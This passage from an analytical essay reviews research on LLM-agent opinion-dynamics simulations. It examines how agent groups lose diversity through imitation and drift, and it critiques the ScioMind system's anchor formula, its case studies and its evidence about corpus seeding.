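- the agent's second rating minus its first.

This correlation was 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one. People also changed their ratings less on average than the models did.

However, the measure doesn't separate imitation from drift. Both sides of the correlation subtract the agent's first rating, so an agent that ignored everyone would still tend to show a positive correlation if it gave a fresh random answer or drifted from an extreme back to the middle. The human figure has the same problem, but the models answered at a temperature of 1.2, which may have added more random variation to their first ratings. Having agents rate the statement twice without seeing others' answers would show how much of the correlation remains.

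Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person's second answer. When the models received the person's actual first answer, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction, but their predictions still missed by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

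The agents changed their stances more often than people did, but usually by less, and they chose extreme positions too rarely. Agents with different profiles also tended to rank the same comments as convincing, whereas people disagreed widely, and the agents' rankings were unrelated to those of the people they represented. If agents are also more likely to follow the arguments they rank highly, one well-written post could move most of a simulated group in the same direction, regardless of their profiles.

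When the models generated the first answers themselves from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution of answers wrong, and their second answers then differed systematically from people's. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation that begins with realistic stances may gradually leave the range in which its updates are realistic, but their experiment had only one update, so it didn't test this. The experiment suggests that seed text is most useful when it reveals a person's position on the topic, which demographics and personality scores failed to do.

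Agents may also disagree less in conversation than one would expect from their stated opinions. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rate statements from 1 to 5, on subjects ranging from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. They paired the agents for conversations, and another model scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. With Qwen2.5 7B, pairs of agents at opposite ends of the preference scale still averaged 3.5 to 3.7 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3.

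In all seven small models tested, agreement fell as the gap between the agents' preferences grew. But stubbornness had little of the expected effect. Among the most opposed pairs, only 6 of 28 combinations with a more persuadable agent produced more agreement than two agents who both described themselves as hard to sway. Mooney and colleagues estimated that opposed pairs should have scored about 1.8, but this assumes that disagreement mirrors agreement exactly, which may not hold for polite human conversation either. The judge was also a small model and may have tended to avoid low scores.

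### Attempts to preserve differences

Fadel and colleagues tested three changes to the prompts and the way agents update:

- **Private replies.** Each agent writes a private reply that nobody else sees, then a public one. The program tells it to give 75% to 95% weight to its own view, with the highest weight when several neighbours have recently moved the same way.
- **Balanced arguments.** The program removes names and near-duplicate arguments, sorts the rest by side, and brings back earlier arguments from a side that has almost vanished. An agent answers twice, with the sides in opposite orders, and its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds must also respond to a devil's advocate.
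- **Reasoning from one's role.** Each agent first writes an observation from the everyday concerns of its role and then has to reason from it. The prompt rules out other agents' agreement as a reason.

| Method | Runs with more variance than without the method | Average variance, round 10 | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs in which variance had halved by round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
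| None | | 0.113 | 2.8 | 105 of 108 |
| Private replies, public stance | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.9 | 89 of 108 |
| Balanced arguments | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 4.0 | 91 of 108 |
| Reasoning from one's role | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.6 | 84 of 108 |

The averages for the round at which variance halved exclude runs where it never did. In most runs, the methods delayed the loss of variance by about one round. Even with balanced arguments, the average final variance was well below the 0.324 that remained when the agents were alone.

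A weaker pull can have this effect because it acts again in every round. In the earlier example, agents that move a fifth of the way towards the average lose half their variance by the second round. Agents that move only a tenth of the way take until the fourth round to lose half, but they have lost 88% after ten. The advantage of private replies shrank accordingly, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.066 in round 10. Balanced arguments kept their advantage, which was 0.109 in round 2 and 0.113 in round 10, perhaps because the method restores missing arguments and blocks some changes. It also made agents more moderate, and its rules depend on the same model that scored the final stances, so the measured gain may be partly an artefact.

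Reasoning from a role changed how agents wrote much more than what they concluded. By round 10, a classifier identified an agent's role from its text 74% of the time, compared with 18% without the method and 16% by chance. But runs with the most recognisable roles didn't keep significantly more variance in their answers. Agents reasoning as nurses and retirees said different things but often reached the same conclusion.

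When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, their stances stayed much further apart, but the agents lost almost as many facts as they did without that instruction. Mixing models seemed to help preserve facts, though most of the apparent benefit may come from including models that lose fewer facts on their own. Groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts on the news issues, compared with 36% for groups of three GPT models. Fully connected groups using only one of the models from the mixed groups kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%.

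Further training can change the model's behaviour directly. Chuang, Tu and colleagues trained three small open models on human discussions, and groups using these models converged less, even on topics absent from the training data, though they still didn't change their opinions quite as people did. A simulation can also use a fixed update rule to hold agents to their starting beliefs, as ScioMind does. If the aim is only to estimate opinion, the simplest solution is to collect the answers before the agents read one another's replies, because about two thirds of the groups' loss in the experiment by Fadel and colleagues had occurred by the second round.

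### What small models reveal about larger ones

The 44% solo loss and the 98 runs out of 108 come from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) made a similar comparison with six commercial models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and answered six survey questions after each round. In the control runs, the agents answered the survey repeatedly without writing or reading any statements. The paper used a mild set of personas, such as a mechanic sceptical of electric vehicles, and a strongly committed set, such as a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity.

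The table gives the final standard deviation of the stances. For the mild personas, the starting standard deviation was 0.47 (a variance of 0.22).

| Model | Mild, alone | Mild, discussion | Committed, alone | Committed, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
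| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |

With mild personas, agents from all six models were less varied after discussion than at the start, as with the small models. Without discussion, the result depended on the model. GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart, while Claude Opus 5 agents lost about 90% of their variance, and discussion did not reduce it further. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended more varied with discussion than without it. The figures from small models therefore can't be used to estimate results for larger ones, although they show why a solo run is necessary.

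The wording of the persona also affected how much of the change came from drift and how much from imitation. With committed personas, every agent in the control runs stayed on its assigned side, so any side-switching in a discussion must have come from taking part in it. After 20 rounds of discussion, 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side and a fifth had switched to the other, while all GPT-4.1 agents stayed on theirs. With mild personas, ranking the models by final spread gave nearly the same order on a second topic, the four-day working week.

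Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated each condition only three to five times, and both topics concerned economic policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Each persona was a single sentence with an explicit point of view. Agents seeded with a mixed set of posts may give up their positions more readily.

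## The ScioMind simulation and what it shows about corpus seeding

In ScioMind, a fixed formula pulls each agent back towards its own memories after every round of discussion, which should slow how quickly the agents come to agree. Yang and colleagues ask whether beliefs taken from a corpus make agents more uniform or "enable greater diversity in beliefs, framings, and interaction patterns". They conclude that corpus-based profiles increase the diversity of opinions. However, they publish no run that changes only the corpus, and the starting stances, the prompt and the formula could each produce disagreement without the corpus.

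### How ScioMind builds an agent

Each agent belongs to one of four groups: citizens, government, business or education. The program labels a third of the agents supportive, a third neutral and a third opposing. It then draws values for each agent's five personality traits from the distributions for that agent's group. Citizens, for example, have an average openness to experience of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

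Next, the program filters a social-media corpus for the topic, fills the agent's memory with passages and derives a numerical starting belief from them. It searches for these passages using the agent's profile, which already contains the assigned stance. The researchers may therefore have chosen the agent's position, with the corpus supplying only reasons and wording.

At each step, an agent receives news and messages from its neighbours in a simulated network. The program retrieves the four memories most similar to this material and puts them in the prompt with the agent's role, personality, current beliefs and emotional state. An OpenAI model writes a message of up to 120 words and outputs the agent's emotion and updated beliefs. The program stores the reply in memory, and from time to time the agent reflects on recent experiences to form longer-term memories. A separate formula calculates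 the agent's new stance.

### The older models behind the formula

The formula combines three models that researchers developed long before language models. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, set them out in a common notation. In the DeGroot model, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

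xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every pair of agents gives some weight to a common third agent, the group approaches consensus from any starting point.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds attachment to one's first opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = gᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where gᵢ is the strength of the attachment, from 0 to 1. Disagreement can then last indefinitely. In one example with four people, opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

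In a bounded-confidence model, agents average only the opinions within a threshold distance of their own. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents at random points between 0 and 1. The agents ended with 38 different opinions at a threshold of 0.01, two at 0.15, and one at 0.25. The change isn't smooth, as Starnini and colleagues note, so a slightly wider threshold can occasionally leave more opinions. But in Hegselmann and Krause's simulations, agents always reached consensus above a threshold of about 0.4.

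### One update, step by step

ScioMind's formula first calculates a social average for agent i:

Sᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ bⱼ / Σ Wᵢⱼ φᵢⱼ.

Here bⱼ is a neighbour's stance and Wᵢⱼ is the trust placed in that neighbour. The factor φᵢⱼ is 1 minus the distance between the two stances, or 0 if that distance exceeds either 1 or the confidence threshold θ. The new stance is

bᵢ = (1 − ρ) Sᵢ + ρ Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the anchor, a stance computed from the agent's memory, and ρ is the anchor's strength.

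Suppose an agent's stance and anchor are both +0.7, and its three equally trusted neighbours are at +0.5, 0 and −0.6. ρ is 0.3 and θ is 0.8. The neighbours' distances from the agent are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so their factors are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The social average is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0) / 1.1, or about 0.36. The table compares the resulting stance with those from the older models, which here give equal weight to the agent and each neighbour they include.

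| Rule | Calculation | New stance |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.6) / 4 | +0.15 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, g = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.15 | +0.32 |
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.8 | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 | +0.40 |
| ScioMind | 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.7 | +0.46 |

The opponent at −0.6 has no effect on the ScioMind agent, and the anchor accounts for almost half of the result. The published pseudocode does not specify whether the network also counts each agent as its own neighbour. If it does, the new stance is +0.58.

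ScioMind's pseudocode oddly gives an agent with no neighbours in range a social average of 0, as if it had heard a neutral opinion. If the program really works this way, the agent in the example would drop from +0.7 to +0.21 in one step. In the model by Hegselmann and Krause, an isolated agent keeps its opinion.

The pseudocode also can't fully describe the runs. It stores the belief change that the language model outputs, but the formula for the new stance doesn't use it directly. In the log of the election simulation, a government agent's own reply moved its view on healthcare affordability by +2.0, the full width of the scale. The formula could produce that jump only if ρ were 1, so the program must sometimes set the belief from the model's reply.

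### What the anchor does

Yang and colleagues report that agents with high openness and weak anchors changed their opinions three to four times as often as agents with low openness and strong anchors. They treat this as an emergent effect that resembles human anchoring. But the formula gives neighbours more influence over agents with weak anchors, which makes this result more likely.

The comparison also requires agents with low openness, who are rare under the published settings. Low openness here means below 0.3, three standard deviations below the citizens' average. If the program draws traits from normal distributions, only about one in eight populations the size of the Australian case study's would contain at least one such agent.

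ScioMind anchors an agent to its own past, whereas "anchoring" in psychology usually refers to the pull of a number or cue that a person has just encountered. Experiments on whether open people are more susceptible to the psychological kind of anchoring have had mixed results, and they don't test how firmly people hold political beliefs.

Language models may have anchors of their own. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied discussions in which no formula controlled the agents' answers. Three copies of a language model ranked possible diseases for a list of symptoms, and each copy read one neighbour's previous answer over five rounds. They fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to the results, along with a model in which an agent's answers are continually drawn toward a hidden anchor that may differ from its first answer.

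They then tested the fitted models on runs they had left out of the fitting. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the hidden anchor explained an average of 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5% for the older models. For Qwen3 32B, all three fitted models did about equally badly, and for gpt-oss-20b, adding the anchor made the predictions much worse. In many runs, the agents' confidence in the correct disease rose above the highest level any agent had started at, which neither older model allows.

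Medical questions have correct answers, so this pull may work differently in a debate about abortion. But if the model does drift towards its own prior there, ScioMind's formula could counteract the drift by holding agents to their memories. If ScioMind's agents keep their positions, the formula may be the reason, and agents with the same seed text but no formula might change theirs.

### The abortion debate

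The first case study simulates reactions to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. The average stance stayed near neutral, at −0.001, while the variance was 0.356. The average distance from neutral, which Yang and colleagues call radicalisation, was 0.493. They conclude that the agents' disagreement was lasting but limited.

They also compared the agents' posts with real tweets about the ruling.

| Share of posts | Simulation | Twitter |
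|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.2% | 97.0% |
| Neutral | 40.2% | 0% |
| Positive | 26.6% | 3.0% |
| Fear | 18.6% | 78.0% |
| Anger | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Joy | 24.1% | 2.5% |

The agents were much calmer than the people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the AI provider's safety rules may be partly responsible, because they suppress extreme replies. The labelling could also exaggerate the gap, since the sample of tweets surprisingly contains no neutral ones. The sentiment figures are sums of the emotion figures (with surprise counted as positive), so they aren't independent evidence.

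The agents also talked about different things. Women's rights was the only topic in both top-ten lists. The reported Jensen–Shannon divergence between the topics was 0.803, close to the maximum of 0.833 that two discussions with no topics in common would score. This maximum applies if the divergence was calculated with natural logarithms and a square root, the only method that reproduces the paper's sentiment divergence from its published sentiment percentages.

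Some of this may be due to different names for the same topic, since the comparison depends on matching labels. Even so, the result counts against the idea that social-media seeding gave the agents the public's concerns. Either the seed posts resembled the tweets in the comparison and most of their subjects didn't appear in the agents' replies, or the corpus was a poor sample of that discussion.

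### The social media ban and the election

The second case study simulates Australia's social media ban with 43 agents, 34 of them citizens. Entropy fell from about 2.3 to 1.3 bits, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is an unfavourable result for diversity. They also report that variance within the role groups fell almost to zero, so agents in the same role became very similar. They describe the overall variance as stable in one passage and declining in another.

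The assigned labels had only a weak connection to the numerical beliefs.

| Assigned stance | Agents | Average belief at the start | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 17 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Neutral | 12 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Opposing | 14 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

The neutral agents began almost as favourable to the ban as the supportive ones. The program derives starting beliefs from the seeded memories, so those memories may not have reflected the assigned stances well, or the program may have derived the beliefs inaccurately. The gap between supporters and opponents grew slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32, so the loss of entropy probably came from agents with the same label becoming more alike.

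In the third case study, about the 2024 US presidential election, 27 of the 32 citizen agents supported the Democratic Party and five supported the Republican Party. All 32 gave inflation and healthcare affordability as reasons. There were also 25 mentions of climate and energy and 15 of jobs. The agents on both sides resembled Group A in the earlier insurance example, whose members disagreed but argued from the same concern.

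Based on the published list of reasons, these voters would score 3.9 on rationale tag diversity, although they all shared two of the reasons. Some of the other tags also overlap, such as "climate action" and "climate and energy policy".

The Democratic lead may reflect the model's prior, the seed text or the discussion. Yang and colleagues warn that incomplete profiles can leave agents open to influence from the model's own values. They don't present the result as a forecast, and the simulation left out the candidates' full programmes and the state-by-state electoral system.

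### Whether the profiles made opinions more diverse

A test of the claim about diversity would change only the profiles. Yang and colleagues say they ran five ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to find out what each does. But the results they describe compare a base version with an anchored version, and they credit the difference to the anchor. The anchored version had a variance of 0.35, while in the base version agents from different camps moved towards neutral.

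Even that comparison may overstate the anchor's effect. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the average stance is close to 0, so any form of averaging will bring the agents together near neutral. Without an anchor, the pseudocode also sets the stance of any agent with no neighbours in range to 0, which could speed this up.

The balanced start could also account for the variance in the abortion debate. Suppose a third of the agents are at −a, a third at 0 and a third at +a. The variance is

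σ² = (a² + 0 + a²) / 3 = 2a² / 3.

Setting this equal to the reported 0.356 gives a = 0.73. The average distance from neutral is then 2a / 3, or 0.487, close to the reported 0.493. The five agents whose posts appear in the paper also fit this pattern, with stances of +0.84, +0.72, 0.00, −0.74 and −0.81. The reported variance differed by only about 0.003 between runs, as we would expect if the setup largely determined it.

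This consistency check can't prove that the agents stayed in three groups, because a population spread evenly from −1 to +1 would also come close to the reported figures, with a variance of 0.333 and an average distance of 0.5. The anchored version in the ablation fits less well. Three equal groups with its variance would have an average distance of 0.48, but Yang and colleagues report 0.56. The distance is averaged over several topics, while the variance covers only the main one, so the two needn't match exactly.

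Yang and colleagues cite a bimodality coefficient of 0.5605 as evidence of stable clusters. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give its formula as

BC = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))),

where s is the skewness, k the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) and n the number of agents. Values above 0.555 point towards two peaks, but 0.555 is also what a uniform distribution gives in a large sample. The coefficient has no proper significance test, and a lopsided distribution with one peak can exceed the threshold.

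A value of 0.5605 is therefore weak evidence of clusters. Three groups of ten agents each would score 0.561, which matches the reported figure, but three very large groups would score 0.667. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of agents in this simulation, so the coefficient isn't enough to tell whether the agents formed three groups or spread out evenly.

### How the confidence threshold could set the spread

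A small calculation shows how much the formula alone can change the result. Suppose the three groups start at −0.73, 0 and +0.73, all agents are connected with equal trust, each agent's anchor stays at its starting stance, and ρ is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the groups are too far apart to influence one another, and the variance stays at 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the neutral agents draw both outer groups toward 0, and the variance falls to 0.26 after one round and eventually to about 0.05.

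The corpus, prompts and starting stances are the same in both cases. Researchers who change the profiles and the threshold together could therefore attribute a large effect to the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues report the opposite effect. In their abortion debate, thresholds above 0.8 increased polarisation and lower ones reduced it. This also contradicts Hegselmann and Krause, whose agents always agreed when the threshold was above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0.8 on ScioMind's scale. Hegselmann and Krause's model has no anchor and lets every agent hear all the others, so the two systems may behave differently, but a complete reversal needs an explanation.

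The rule for isolated agents may explain the discrepancy. A low threshold leaves more agents with no neighbours in range, and the pseudocode then moves them towards neutral, which reduces the variance. Alternatively, the threshold in the experiment may have measured similarity, so that a high value admitted only like-minded neighbours, although the pseudocode defines it as a distance. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the threshold results are a poor basis for judging how open real people are to opposing views, which is one of the uses Yang and colleagues propose.

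They also asked social scientists to judge whether the polarisation, clustering and convergence looked realistic, and used these judgements to adjust the threshold and the anchor strength. This is a reasonable way to make a simulation plausible. But if they adjusted the settings until the agents disagreed realistically, we can't conclude from the remaining disagreement that the corpus caused it.

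### What the agents wrote

The prompt includes explicit instructions to vary the reasoning. It assigns each agent a core rationale and a rhetorical style, tells it to avoid "generic talking points", and bans phrases such as "common ground", "balanced approach" and "my family and community". The ban suggests that the model tended to use these phrases. Agents without seed text might vary their language just as much under the same instructions, so the wording of the replies is poor evidence of the corpus's effect.

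The sample posts are still rather alike. An abortion-rights supporter with a stance of +0.72 worries about "my family's access to healthcare decisions". A moderate at 0.00 wonders whether the ruling will "really change my family's access to healthcare". An opponent of abortion at −0.81 is frustrated that the ruling could affect their family's future choices and cost of living if healthcare becomes more complicated. Another opponent, at −0.74, doubts that people will ever find "common ground", one of the banned phrases.

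The post by the agent at −0.81 doesn't match its numerical belief. Someone strongly opposed to abortion would probably welcome the end of *Roe v. Wade*, but this agent says it isn't thrilled about the decision. If such mismatches are common, the variance of the numerical beliefs overstates how much the agents disagree in what they write. Five published examples are too few to show how common they are, but a blind scorer, like the one Fadel and colleagues used, could check every post.

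A related problem is that a transcript often doesn't show whether a change of stance came from new evidence, anchoring, role drift, imitation or a change in the retrieved text. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes this problem in its abstract and introduces another system for simulating deliberation, which extracts arguments into a structured memory and updates the stance with a rule that has separate settings for uptake of evidence and attachment to prior beliefs. A record of this kind would help trace how an individual seed post affects a ScioMind agent.

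### The limitations Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a better test

Yang and colleagues say realistic diversity would need much richer human data and probably larger changes to the system. They think sampled traits and templates for reasons can't replace differences that come from culture, class, identity and years of experience. They also say current models struggle to reproduce hate speech and harassment. They call the social media ban results "simulation-internal evidence", meaning the results concern the modelled society, not Australia. They leave calibration against opinion surveys to future work.

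These limits make the simulation less realistic, but a simulation could answer the question about corpus seeding without being realistic. To do so, a researcher would keep the agents' assigned stances, traits and network fixed and change only the contents of their memories. Agents in one population could receive no posts, in a second they could all receive the same posts, in a third each could receive posts by a different author, and in a fourth they could receive posts on an unrelated subject. The researcher would also have to remove the prompt's instructions to vary language or keep them identical across all populations.

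The prompt's layout would need to stay the same too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same persona as either a paragraph or a bullet list and had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Changing the format lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points. The largest effect of format was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

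Those figures come from a game with explicit payoffs, and opinions may be less sensitive to layout. But replacing a short static profile with a list of retrieved memories changes both format and content, and a researcher who tests only one model could mistake one effect for the other. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several models before generalizing about language-model agents.

Another difficulty is that ScioMind uses an agent's memory twice. The retrieved posts influence what the model writes, and the whole memory determines the anchor in the formula. Different posts could therefore keep agents' stances apart even if the model ignored the posts. To separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of the formula, researchers could run each population with the anchor on and off, and record the agents' first answers before any discussion.
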